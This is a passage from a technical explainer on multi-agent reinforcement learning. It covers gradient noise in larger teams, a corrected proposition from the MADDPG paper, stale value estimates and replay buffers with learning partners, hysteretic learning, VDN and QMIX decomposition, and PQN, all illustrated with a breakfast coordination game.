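which is smallest at $M = (2v/d^2)^{1/3}$. For the partner above, with $d = 0.001$ and $v = 0.5625$, the best batch is about 104 breakfasts. A partner that changes ten times as fast brings this down to about 22 and roughly doubles the smallest error the agent can achieve. REINFORCE is unbiased for the policies that generated the data, which is a weaker property than being unbiased for the policies the agent faces now.

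Simultaneous updates don't remove the trade-off entirely either. They prevent drift within a batch, but larger batches still mean fewer updates. A thousand breakfasts are enough for a hundred updates with batches of 10, but only ten with batches of 100.

### What happens with more agents?

With one partner, 9 breakfasts were enough to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) gives a widely cited argument that the noise problem gets exponentially worse in larger teams. In its example, $N$ agents each play 1 with probability $\theta_i$, initially 0.5, and 0 otherwise, and the team earns 1 if all actions are equal. Its Proposition 1 is that a single-sample gradient estimate points in the right direction (has a positive inner product with the true gradient) with probability proportional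 to $0.5^N$.

As printed, the proposition is wrong. The expected reward is

$$J = \prod_i \theta_i + \prod_i (1 - \theta_i)$$

and its derivative with respect to any $\theta_i$ at 0.5 is $0.5^{N-1} - 0.5^{N-1} = 0$. "All play 1" and "all play 0" pull equally hard in opposite directions. There is no right direction at the starting point, so the probability is zero for every $N$.

The proof in the appendix treats a different game, in which the team earns 1 only if everyone plays 1. There the true gradient for each agent is $0.5^{N-1}$. An agent's estimate is 2 if all play 1, which happens with probability $0.5^N$, and 0 otherwise. (The appendix drops a factor of 2 here, which cancels in the signal-to-noise ratio.) The ratio comes out as

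$$\frac{0.5^{N-1}}{2\sqrt{0.5^N - 0.5^{2N}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2^N - 1}}$$

| | $N = 2$ | $N = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an episode gives any step | 1 in 4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| True gradient | 0.5 | 0.00195 |
| Variance | 0.75 | 0.0039 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 0.062 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.577 | 0.031 |
| Episodes until noise equals gradient | 3 | 1,023 |

The corrected claim holds but is easy to misread. An episode that doesn't produce a correct step produces no step at all, because its reward is zero, so no agent ever moves in the wrong direction. With ten agents, the team waits about a thousand episodes on average for a correct step.

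The variance also falls as the team grows. Lowe and colleagues point this out, although their abstract says that policy gradient suffers from variance that increases with the number of agents. The signal-to-noise ratio gets worse because the gradient shrinks faster than the noise. From two agents to ten, the gradient falls 256-fold and the standard deviation only 14-fold. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, cites Roberts and Tedrake's experiments as showing that this ratio tracks how well an algorithm learns from a fixed number of trials.

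The probability of a correct step is a poorer guide to noise than the variance. Suppose the ten agents subtract a tiny positive baseline from the reward. After a failed episode, each agent then moves slightly away from the action it just took, which is a step in the right direction whenever more agents played 0 than 1. The baseline raises the probability of a correct step from 0.1 per cent to about 38 per cent but leaves the variance practically unchanged. Even the best constant baseline, the average reward, removes only about 0.1 per cent of the variance.

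Lowe and colleagues also write that value-function baselines, the usual remedy for high variance, are problematic with several agents because of non-stationarity. Given the Morning Game numbers, that seems too pessimistic. An outdated baseline still leaves the gradient unbiased, and it must be quite inaccurate to be worse than no baseline. In the game where everyone must play 1, baselines help little because there is almost no variance they can remove.

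An exact local critic would remove all the noise in that game. But with ten agents it would have to learn that playing 1 is worth 0.00195, from a reward that arrives once in 512 tries. This value is also sensitive to what the other nine agents do, and increases fivefold if each raises its probability of playing 1 from 0.5 to 0.6.

Noise is probably only one of the problems in practice. Lowe and colleagues tested several algorithms on a task with two agents. A speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the target, and a listener has to move to it, relying on the speaker's signals to know which one it is. After 25,000 episodes, listeners trained with REINFORCE reached the target in 13.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 17.2 per cent for an ordinary actor-critic method and 24.8 per cent for deep Q-networks, so learned values helped only a little. The typical listener ignored the speaker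 and went to the middle of the landmarks.

They attribute this to an inconsistent learning signal. If the speaker names the right colour but the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker is penalised for a correct message. Policy-gradient methods could solve an easier version in which the listener only had to name the colour in a single step. That fits the explanation, since more time steps give the listener more chances to make a mistake after a correct message.

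### Noise that grows with the team

In other games the variance does rise with the number of agents. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) splits the advantage of a joint action into a contribution from each agent in turn. Agent 1's contribution is the advantage of its action with the other agents' actions averaged out, agent 2's is the advantage of its action given agent 1's, and so on. The variances of these contributions add up to the variance of the joint advantage. In the Morning Game with even choices, this variance is 1.5. Agent 1's choice accounts for 0.25 of it, and agent 2's choice, given agent 1's, accounts for the other 1.25.

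They then compare two gradient estimates for one agent, one based on the exact value of the joint action and the other on an exact local value. The joint-action estimate has extra variance, and their bound on it grows linearly with the number of agents and with the square of the agents' local advantages. An agent's local advantage is how much its action changes the outcome, given what the others did. REINFORCE has this extra noise too, because a sampled return depends on everyone's actions. The result is compatible with the example of Lowe and colleagues, where everyone must play 1, because a single agent's action hardly ever matters in a large team and the squared advantages therefore shrink faster than the team grows.

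Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, turn this bound into an approximation, with one term for the agent's own exploration and one that grows with the number of other agents. They tested it in a congestion game that lasts a single step. Each of $N$ agents sends one unit of demand to one of $N$ resources with different capacities $c_n$. If $x_n$ units arrive at resource $n$, everyone receives the reward

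$$r = -\sum_n \frac{x_n^2}{c_n}$$

Yang and Liu measured how far 4,000 sampled gradient estimates scattered around the exact gradient, which has a closed form in this game. The policies were random and fixed, so nothing in the game was non-stationary. Even with the exact average return subtracted as a baseline, the variance per agent rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. To keep the error constant, the batch would have to grow with the number of agents.

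The absolute figures depend on the reward's scale. This reward sums costs over all resources, so it grows with the team. If the agents received the average cost per resource instead, the variance would fall from 0.36 to 0.0025 as the team grew. But the gradient would shrink by the same factor as the standard deviation, so learning would be just as hard. Learning is hard because one agent's choice affects only a small part of a sum that everyone else is also changing.

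### Descent-guided policy gradient

Yang and Liu's remedy, descent-guided policy gradient (DG-PG), uses outside knowledge. Engineers often have a mathematical model of how a good system state looks, even if it doesn't say what each agent should do. In the congestion game, a good state has loads proportional to capacity. Call the actual loads $x$ and these reference loads $\tilde x$. The method measures the deviation $\tfrac12 \lVert x - \tilde x \rVert^2$ and works out how each agent's action changes it. For an agent that chose resource $n$, this is simply $x_n - \tilde x_n$, the excess load on that resource. The agent then follows a mixture of two estimates:

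$$\hat g = (1 - w)\, \hat g_{\text{return}} - w\, \hat g_{\text{deviation}}$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. The variance of the guidance part levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards, because the excess load on one resource depends on far fewer agents than the total cost does.

Yang and Liu prove that with the best choice of $w$, the variance of the mixture stays bounded however large the team is. But the best $w$ approaches 1 as the team grows, so very large teams learn almost entirely from the model. At any fixed weight, the return's contribution to the variance still grows with $N$. With $w = 0.9$, which they used for 100 agents or more in their larger tasks, that contribution would be $0.1^2 \times 5{,}700 = 57$ in the congestion game with 1,500 agents, a hundredfold reduction. Their convergence theorem assumes both a fixed weight and a bounded variance, and these assumptions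 conflict as the team grows.

Yang and Liu also prove that the guidance does not change the stationary points of the original objective (the policies at which its gradient is zero). The proof assumes that moving the system towards the reference always improves the expected return. With sufficiently flexible policies, this assumption rules out any stationary point at which the system differs from the reference. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the more realistic case, which they want to allow, where the system can never reach the reference exactly. In a test with 50 agents, a weight of 0.2 ended with a slightly better score than 0.8 (−8.75 versus −9.04). The difference could reflect a small bias from the guidance, although each setting had only three runs.

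The main experiments simulate a data centre in which agents assign incoming jobs to servers. Scores are negative because they penalise queues and energy use. The comparison methods were two multi-agent versions of PPO: independent PPO (IPPO), in which every agent has a local value function, and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which uses a centralized one. With two agents, all three methods performed about equally well. With larger teams they did not:

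| Agents | DG-PG | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

The PPO variants trained for 500 episodes and DG-PG for 200. At 1,500 agents, Yang and Liu ran only their own method, DG-PG, which scored −10.41. A centralized rule that puts each job on the fullest server with enough room scored −10.66, and random assignment scored −29.01. With 50 or more agents, the agents chose only a group of servers, and a fixed rule picked the server within it. In a second task, controlling 1,500 power generators, DG-PG scored −13.83 and a centralized greedy controller scored −18.15.

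These large differences are weak evidence about noise. DG-PG receives a model of good load balancing that the PPO variants lack. One MAPPO run had a load-balancing bonus in its reward and still failed, which suggests that it matters whether the guidance is specific to each agent. The PPO variants also had problems unrelated to team size. With neural networks, they failed in about 20 tuning runs with five or even two agents, so Yang and Liu used linear models for all three methods in the comparison above. They attribute part of the difficulty to the task's uneven servers and changing job arrivals.

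The failed runs show the drawback of a learned value. When the networks were updated many times per episode, the critic learned well and explained up to 70 per cent of the variation in returns. But the policy was updated just as often on noisy advantages, and it settled on one poor action within 50 to 70 episodes. With few updates, the policy stayed flexible, but the critic explained at most 30 per cent of the variation. Runs with settings in between oscillated for 1,000 episodes without converging.

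### Noise near the optimum

Han and Yang also studied how the rising noise-to-signal ratio near the optimum affects training in their single-agent control systems. In one simple system, the policy was already close to optimal when a single noisy step sharply reduced the randomness of its actions. The ratio then jumped and the policy collapsed. A larger batch delayed the collapse and exact gradients prevented it, so sampling noise was the cause.

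A baseline can prevent the blow-up, but it has to be accurate. In Han and Yang's linear systems, an exact baseline keeps the estimates bounded as the randomness $\sigma$ of the actions goes to zero. If the baseline has an error that doesn't shrink along with $\sigma$, the blow-up can remain. As in the Morning Game, the variance added by a baseline error grows in proportion to the squared length of $\nabla \log \pi$. Here that squared length is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the same error add a hundred times as much variance. An outdated baseline that does little harm early in training may therefore add much more variance later, as $\sigma$ shrinks.

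How far this carries over to several agents is less clear, because the partners' randomness can disappear as well. The Morning Game shows both possibilities. If the partner keeps flipping a coin while agent 1 becomes nearly certain to eat cereal, the variance of the plain REINFORCE estimate divided by the squared gradient rises from 9 at even odds to about 54 at 99 per cent cereal. If both agents improve together, so that cereal and milk have the same probability $x$, the ratio is

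$$\frac{10}{(4x - 1)^2} - 1$$

The ratio falls from 9 at $x = 0.5$ to about 0.5 at $x = 0.9$, so REINFORCE gets relatively less noisy as the team approaches the best breakfast. The ratio is infinite at $x = 0.25$, where the gradient vanishes. This point is the boundary between learning cereal with milk and learning pickles with vodka. At $x = 0.3$ the ratio is still 249, so a team that starts there needs about 250 breakfasts per update to make the noise as small as the gradient. With smaller batches, the team can easily drift across the boundary and settle on pickles with vodka.

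## How do value-based methods cope when their values go out of date?

While a partner is learning, a learned value always lags behind the partner's current behaviour. The lag depends on the step size, the number of predictions between a state and the reward, and the age of the data.

### The lag of a single value

Suppose an agent keeps an estimate $Q_k$ of an action's value. The true value $q_k$ rises by $v$ between updates because the partner is learning. Each update moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new sample, which is $q_k$ plus independent noise $\varepsilon_k$ with variance $\sigma^2$:

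$$Q_{k+1} = Q_k + \alpha\,(q_k + \varepsilon_k - Q_k), \qquad q_{k+1} = q_k + v$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the error $e_k = Q_k - q_k$:

$$e_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,e_k + \alpha\,\varepsilon_k - v$$

After enough updates, the average error $\bar e$ and its variance $S$ stop changing. Then $\bar e = (1-\alpha)\bar e - v$ and $S = (1-\alpha)^2 S + \alpha^2\sigma^2$, so

$$\bar e = -\frac{v}{\alpha}, \qquad S = \frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{2-\alpha}$$

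A smaller step size reduces the noise but increases the lag $v/\alpha$. In the Morning Game with $p$ near 0.5, cereal returns 3 or 0 about equally often, so $\sigma^2 = 2.25$. If $p$ rises by 0.01 between updates, the value of cereal rises by $v = 0.03$. The last column below is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Step size $\alpha$ | Lag | Standard deviation | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
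| 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.15 | 1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The best step size minimises $v^2/\alpha^2 + \alpha\sigma^2/(2-\alpha)$. When $\alpha$ is small, $2-\alpha$ is close to 2, and the minimum is near

$$\alpha^* \approx \Big(\frac{4v^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{1/3} \approx 0.12$$

The exact best step size is 0.113, but the typical error is about 0.45 either way. If the partner changes eight times as fast, the best step size is roughly four times as large and the typical error doubles.

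A slow learner can rank the wrong action highest well before its lag has fully built up. Suppose $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in 40 steps, and the agent tries both dishes at each step. With $\alpha = 0.02$, its final estimates average 0.67 for cereal and 0.78 for pickles, although cereal is now worth three times as much as pickles. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they average 1.20 and 0.60.

Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves a general bound on the cumulative squared error of such estimates. With no bootstrapping and independent noise, the bound reduces to the sum of the two terms above plus a term for the initial error. For a simple model with Gaussian noise and moderate drift, Khodadadian also proves that no estimator, even one that uses future observations, can beat a well-chosen constant step size by more than a constant factor. That factor is about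 8,000 in the proof, so the result is more informative about how the error grows with drift than about its size.

An agent usually doesn't know $v$ or $\sigma^2$. Khodadadian therefore runs several copies of the estimate with step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. Scoring the copies requires an additional unbiased sample of the current value at every step.

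### Bootstrapping adds delay

With bootstrapping, a state's target contains the estimate for the next state, including its lag. Suppose the agent takes a few uneventful steps towards the kitchen before each breakfast, and updates each state once per episode. The estimate for the breakfast itself lags by $v/\alpha$. One step earlier, the true value rises by $\gamma v$ per episode. The target there is already too low by $\gamma v/\alpha$, and the estimate follows the target with a further lag of $\gamma v/\alpha$. The same thing happens at each step further back, so $m$ steps before breakfast the total lag is

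$$(m+1)\,\gamma^m\,\frac{v}{\alpha}$$

Dividing by the drift at that state, $\gamma^m v$, gives a delay of $(m+1)/\alpha$ updates. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of the breakfast is 10 episodes out of date, and the value five steps earlier is 60.

Learning from the full sampled return would reduce the delay to 10 episodes in every state but add noise. Targets that mix sampled rewards and predictions with a weight $\lambda$, as in generalized advantage estimation, fall in between, with a delay of $(1 + m(1-\lambda))/\alpha$ updates.

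The effect is larger when a state can lead back to itself, as in the crate game. For a process with only one state, Khodadadian's model gives a lag of $v/(\alpha(1-\gamma))$. In addition, the value itself drifts faster than the reward. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the Bellman operator, the rule that computes the targets, changes by at most $\eta$, the value function it leads to changes by at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. If the average reward in a one-state process drifts by $\eta$ per update, these two effects together give a lag of

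$$\frac{\eta}{\alpha\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, if the average reward rises by only 0.0001 per update, the value estimate ends up 10 too low. For scale, an average reward of 1 corresponds to a value of 100.

Khodadadian applies the bound to bootstrapped value estimates in general, but under strong assumptions. The agent must have a simulator that can sample from every state, and the long-run frequency of each state must stay the same while the environment changes. Learning partners will usually violate the second assumption, because their new policies lead to different states.

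### Greedy partners jump, softmax partners slide

So far the partner's policy has changed at a steady rate. Whether it does so in practice depends on how the partner turns its values into actions. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch its action completely. A softmax agent chooses each action with a probability that increases smoothly with its estimate:

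$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\text{temp}}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\text{temp}}}$$

Suppose the cereal eater's estimate for cereal goes from 0.01 below its estimate for pickles to 0.01 above. With softmax at a temperature of 0.5, the probability of cereal rises by 0.01, and milk becomes worth 0.03 more to the partner. If the cereal eater is instead greedy but explores at random 10 per cent of the time, the probability of cereal jumps from 0.05 to 0.95, and the value of milk jumps from 0.15 to 2.85.

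A sudden change in a value causes more tracking error than a gradual change of the same size. If a value rises by 1.2 and an agent tracks it with step size $\alpha = 0.1$, the squared error summed over all updates is 7.6 when the value jumps and 2.8 when it rises evenly over 40 updates.

Greedy policies based on neural networks can change very often. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two variants of deep Q-networks (DQN) on Atari video games and found that a single update changed the greedy action in about 9 per cent of states for one variant and 6 per cent for the other. The team had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the action in 10 per cent of states, and the median guess was 1,000. This churn stayed high when the team held the training data fixed, and also when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with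 sampled returns. It dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function.

These were single-agent experiments, and the churn often helped because it made the agent explore. Churn is more of a problem when the agent has partners. If five partners each independently change their action in 10 per cent of states per update, at least one partner changes in 41 per cent of states. A switch between two actions that one agent values equally can also matter a great deal to another agent. At $p = 0.25$, cereal and pickles are worth the same to the agent that chooses between them, but when that agent switches from always eating pickles to always eating cereal, the value of milk to its partner rises from 0 to 3.

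However, switching doesn't cause lag if the partner switches back and forth much faster than the agent updates its values. The agent then learns an average over both actions, so the switching acts more like noise than drift.

### Old data in the replay buffer

When an agent's partners are also learning, old records in its replay buffer are no longer valid samples of the environment, because they omit the partners' actions and the recorded rewards and next states depend on the partners' old policies. An independent Q-learner trained on these records learns values for a mixture of the policies its partners followed while the buffer was filling.

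Suppose a buffer holds the last 5,000 breakfasts and the partner jumps from $p = 0.1$ to $p = 0.5$. The average milk frequency in the buffer exceeds 0.25 only after new records make up 37.5 per cent of it, which takes 1,875 breakfasts. Until then, an agent that fits the buffer perfectly prefers pickles, so more training on the same buffer doesn't help. Without a buffer, about five tries of each dish were enough at $\alpha = 0.1$.

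The simplest solutions are to switch replay off or to keep only recent experience, and *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists early examples of both. But a short buffer provides less of the varied data that neural networks benefit from. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to keep a large buffer.

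Their first method reweights old records. When an agent stores a step, it also stores the probability that the other agents' policies gave to the actions they took. When it trains on that step later, it multiplies the loss by the ratio of the current probability to the stored one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i} \frac{\pi_{-a}^{\text{now}}(\mathbf{u}_{-a} \mid s)}{\pi_{-a}^{\text{then}}(\mathbf{u}_{-a} \mid s)}\,\big(y_i - Q(s, u; \theta)\big)^2$$

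Here $u$ is the agent's own action, $\mathbf{u}_{-a}$ are the other agents' actions, and $y_i$ is the Q-learning target for record $i$. The agent needs access to the others' policies, so this is a method for centralized training.

If $p$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, each old breakfast with milk gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and each with vodka gets $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. The weighted average reward for cereal is then 1.5, the correct value. But the estimate depends heavily on a few records, so the agent needs 2.8 times as many old breakfasts as new ones to reach the same accuracy. The ratios multiply across partners, so with ten partners that all change this way, the factor is about 27,000.

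To control the variance, Foerster and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which brings back some bias. In the Morning Game, milk breakfasts would get a weight of 2 instead of 5. Cereal would be valued at 0.86 and pickles at 0.71, so the ranking is right but the gap is much too small. When agents see only part of the state, the weights are approximate even without limits, because the other agents' actions also depend on their private histories.

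Their second method gives the network extra inputs, called a fingerprint, that indicate when a record was made. Ideally, an agent's values would depend directly on the other agents' policies, but a policy network has far too many parameters to use as an input. However, the buffer contains only records made under policies the other agents actually went through, and these policies form a single path over time. To identify a point on that path, they used the training episode number and the exploration rate, which is the probability that an agent acts at random. A network with these inputs can learn that cereal was worth 0.3 early on and is worth 1.5 now, so old records still help it learn without pulling down the current estimate.

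The tests of both methods used battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with three soldiers against three and five against five. Each agent controlled one soldier and saw only the area around it, while the game's built-in AI controlled the enemies. The team was rewarded for damage to the enemy and for the health its soldiers had left at the end. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, with the exploration rate falling from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. The agents used either feed-forward networks, which take only the current observation as input, or recurrent networks, which also retain information from earlier in the episode.

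Agents without replay did worst in every setting, even though ordinary replay trained the other agents on outdated records. Once exploration became rare, the data for agents without replay came almost entirely from their own greedy behaviour, and their value estimates for other situations got worse. Lack of variety in the data evidently harmed these networks more than its age did.

Fingerprints greatly improved the feed-forward networks, while importance weights helped only slightly. As the policies became nearly deterministic, most weights became tiny, and few records contributed much to learning. Combining the two methods was no better than using fingerprints alone. Recurrent networks gained less, and in the three-soldier battles neither method helped them. They could already estimate roughly when in training an episode had taken place from what had happened in it so far, such as teammates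 moving at random. A linear model could predict the exploration rate from the network's memory.

### Hysteretic and lenient learning

In cooperative games, an agent can also treat good and bad outcomes differently, which importance weights and fingerprints don't do. A good action may lead to a low return because a partner was exploring or hadn't yet learned its part, so the agent may do better to ignore that return.

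Distributed Q-learning goes furthest and never lowers an estimate. *SCC-rFMQ Learning in Cooperative Markov Games with Continuous Actions* (2018) notes that it finds optimal policies in deterministic cooperative games but may fail in games with randomness. Hysteretic Q-learning is a milder version with two learning rates. If $\delta$ is the target minus the current estimate, the update is

$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q + \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ Q + \beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \beta < \alpha$$

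As Amato points out, this becomes ordinary Q-learning as $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$, and distributed Q-learning as $\beta$ goes to 0 and $\alpha$ to 1.

Suppose an action pays $H$ with probability $x$ and otherwise nothing. The estimate settles where the upward and downward updates balance, at

$$Q = \frac{\alpha x H}{\alpha x + \beta(1-x)}$$

If the partner brings milk one time in ten, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$ the hysteretic agent's estimates settle at 1.58 for cereal and 0.99 for pickles. It therefore chooses cereal, even though cereal currently earns only 0.3 on average. This gives the partner a reason to switch to milk, so the pair can reach the better breakfast. An ordinary Q-learner would choose pickles, which gives the partner a reason to keep bringing vodka. The hysteretic agent prefers cereal whenever $p$ is above about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary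 Q-learner, so its choice is much less sensitive to the partner's learning.

However, the agent can't tell a clumsy partner from bad luck. Suppose it chooses between a dish that always gives a reward of 1 and a mystery dish that gives 3 one time in ten and otherwise 0, regardless of what the partner does. Its value estimate for the mystery dish settles at 1.58, as it did for cereal, because the rewards have the same distribution. The agent therefore keeps choosing the mystery dish and earns an average of 0.3 per breakfast instead of 1.

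Tuning $\beta$ hardly helps. With a partner that brings milk one time in ten, the agent prefers cereal only if $\beta$ is below $0.23\alpha$, but it wrongly prefers the mystery dish if $\beta$ is below $0.22\alpha$, so only the narrow range between them avoids both mistakes. Papers differ on how serious this problem is. *SCC-rFMQ* rates hysteretic learning as good in stochastic games, while *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that misleading random rewards still tend to draw it towards poor policies. Results will depend on how often the lucky payoffs occur and how large they are.

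Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. The agent ignores most low returns at first, then fewer as it tries the same action more often in the same situation. According to *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the aim is to avoid relative overgeneralization, in which agents settle on a safe but inferior joint policy because their partners' exploration makes the better one look bad. A lenient agent eventually learns ordinary averages, so it would discover that the mystery dish is worth only 0.3. But if the optimism fades before the partner has learned to stop bringing vodka, the agent goes back to pickles.

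### Value decomposition

A team that trains together can also learn one joint value function, $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, which takes all the agents' actions as inputs. A change in a partner's behaviour therefore doesn't make its values wrong. For example, cereal with milk gives a reward of 3 however often the partner brings milk. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and after training each agent has to choose its action alone.

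Value decomposition networks (VDN) solve both problems by writing the joint value as a sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(s, a_i)$$

In practice, each $Q_i$ depends on agent $i$'s own history instead of the full state. The training program computes a Q-learning target from the team reward, compares it with the sum of the $Q_i$, and adjusts all the terms together, with no separate target for each. The sum is largest when each agent maximises its own term, so finding the best joint action for four agents with five actions each requires comparing 20 values instead of 625.

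QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the agents' values. The only condition is that raising an agent's value must never lower the total:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

This monotonicity condition is enough to guarantee that each agent can still choose its action alone. QMIX enforces it by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. A second network computes these weights from the full state, so the values can combine differently in different states. After training, the agents no longer need either network.

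A monotonic function can't represent a game in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Rashid and colleagues give the example of a game with two actions, A and B, that pays 2 if both agents choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 otherwise. The Morning Game is of this kind too. If all four breakfasts are equally common in the data, the closest fits are:

| Breakfast | True reward | Best fit with VDN | Best fit with QMIX |
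|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal, milk | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Cereal, vodka | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pickles, milk | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pickles, vodka | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Both fits lead to the right breakfast, but VDN underestimates its value. Rashid and colleagues showed how such an error can spread through bootstrapping. In their two-step game, the first agent decides whether the pair will play a safe game, where the reward is always 7, or a riskier one, where it can reach 8. VDN estimated the best outcome of the riskier game at 6.51, so its agents chose the safe game and earned 7. QMIX could represent the riskier game exactly, and its agents earned 8.

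*Weighted QMIX* (2020) explains that VDN and QMIX both try to estimate the optimal joint value function, which is a property of the game and doesn't change when the agents learn. If VDN's sum or QMIX's mixing network can represent that function, a teammate's learning doesn't make old records misleading, and the team can use a replay buffer much as a single agent would. For example, suppose two robots deliver parcels separately and share the total reward. An independent learner's values rise whenever its partner improves, but VDN can assign that improvement to the partner's term.

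If the function can't fit exactly, its estimates again depend on the partner's policy, because the closest fit depends on which joint actions the agents have been taking most often. Suppose the agents choose independently, one picking cereal 10 per cent of the time and the other picking milk 10 per cent of the time. VDN then prefers pickles to cereal by the same margin as an independent learner, whose estimates are 0.9 for pickles and 0.3 for cereal. The best QMIX fit also changes, to 1 for pickles with vodka and about 0.16 for every other combination. Both methods can therefore get stuck on the worse breakfast, even though the rewards have never changed.

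Even with a perfect fit, the targets move as the estimates used to compute them improve, as they do for a single agent. VDN and QMIX also only cover teammates that train together for a shared reward, so a learning opponent still changes the environment for the whole team.

Researchers still build on these methods. For instance, *QSIM* (2026) corrects for overestimated values in VDN, QMIX and the related method QPLEX.

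### Q-learning without a replay buffer

The StarCraft results suggested that deep Q-learning needs a replay buffer to keep its training data varied. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) get that variety from many copies of the environment running in parallel. Their algorithm, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), plays a few steps in every copy, trains on them, and then discards them. It also doesn't use the older copy of the network that DQN uses to compute targets.

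PQN calculates its targets backwards from the last step it has played:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\Big[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')\Big]$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the ordinary Q-learning target. In the team's Atari tests, $\lambda = 0.65$ did best, clearly ahead of 0. In the example with five steps before breakfast and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.65$ would reduce the delay of the earliest value from 60 episodes to about 28, if the sampled steps reach the breakfast. Such targets are hard to combine with a replay buffer, because the later rewards in an old record came from an old policy.

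PQN uses layer normalization for stability, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. Q-learning with a neural network can diverge because an update to one state's value also changes the target it is moving towards. Normalization limits this feedback. Gallici and colleagues prove that with normalization, a mild penalty on large weights and a wide enough network, the values converge even without a buffer or a second network. The theorem assumes a fixed environment and step sizes that shrink to zero. If partners keep learning, such step sizes would make the lag $v/\alpha$ grow without limit.

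For teams, Gallici and colleagues combined PQN with VDN, and it outperformed QMIX and multi-agent PPO in a fast version of the StarCraft battles. This doesn't show that fresh data solved the problem of changing partners, because PQN also differs from the older methods in its normalization and targets. Their main argument against buffers in multi-agent tasks is memory, since a buffer must store every agent's observations and can need hundreds of gigabytes. When they added a buffer of a million steps to PQN in one test, it reached the same final performance but took about six times as long to train.

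Most later work with PQN is on single agents. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) uses it as the basis for a new Atari network, and *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) compares it with PPO to see how each uses parallel data. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it to study agents whose tasks change over time. *JaxRobotarium* (2025), a platform for training teams of robots, is an exception. Its PQN agents learn from 256 parallel environments with $\lambda = 0.3$, while its QMIX agents use 8 environments and a replay buffer of 5,000 entries.

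PQN removes the delay that comes from old data, but it keeps the delay from the step size and part of the delay from bootstrapping. Its agents still choose the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random exploration, so their partners face a sudden change in behavior whenever a different action's estimate becomes the highest.

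## Does a critic that sees every agent solve both problems?

A local critic goes out of date because it averages over the partners' actions, which it doesn't receive as inputs. A joint critic receives them during training. Many algorithms use a joint critic, which is meant to give values that are both less noisy than sampled returns and less sensitive to the partners' learning.

### The argument for a joint critic

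Lowe and colleagues start from a property of Markov games. Once the actions of all agents are known, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on anyone's policy:

$$P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}, \pi'_1, \dots, \pi'_n)$$

The policies determine how often each joint action occurs, but not what it leads to. In the Morning Game, a joint critic that has seen each of the four breakfasts once has therefore learned all their values, and these stay the same however the partner's milk probability $p$ changes.

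Their algorithm is called MADDPG, for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. Each agent $i$ has an actor $\mu_i$ that turns its own observation $o_i$ into a single action, with no randomness. It also has its own joint critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $x$ contains all agents' observations and possibly more of the state. Since every agent has a separate critic, the agents can have different or even opposed rewards. Training repeats four steps:

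1. The agents act, with some random noise added for exploration. A replay buffer stores everyone's observations, actions and rewards.
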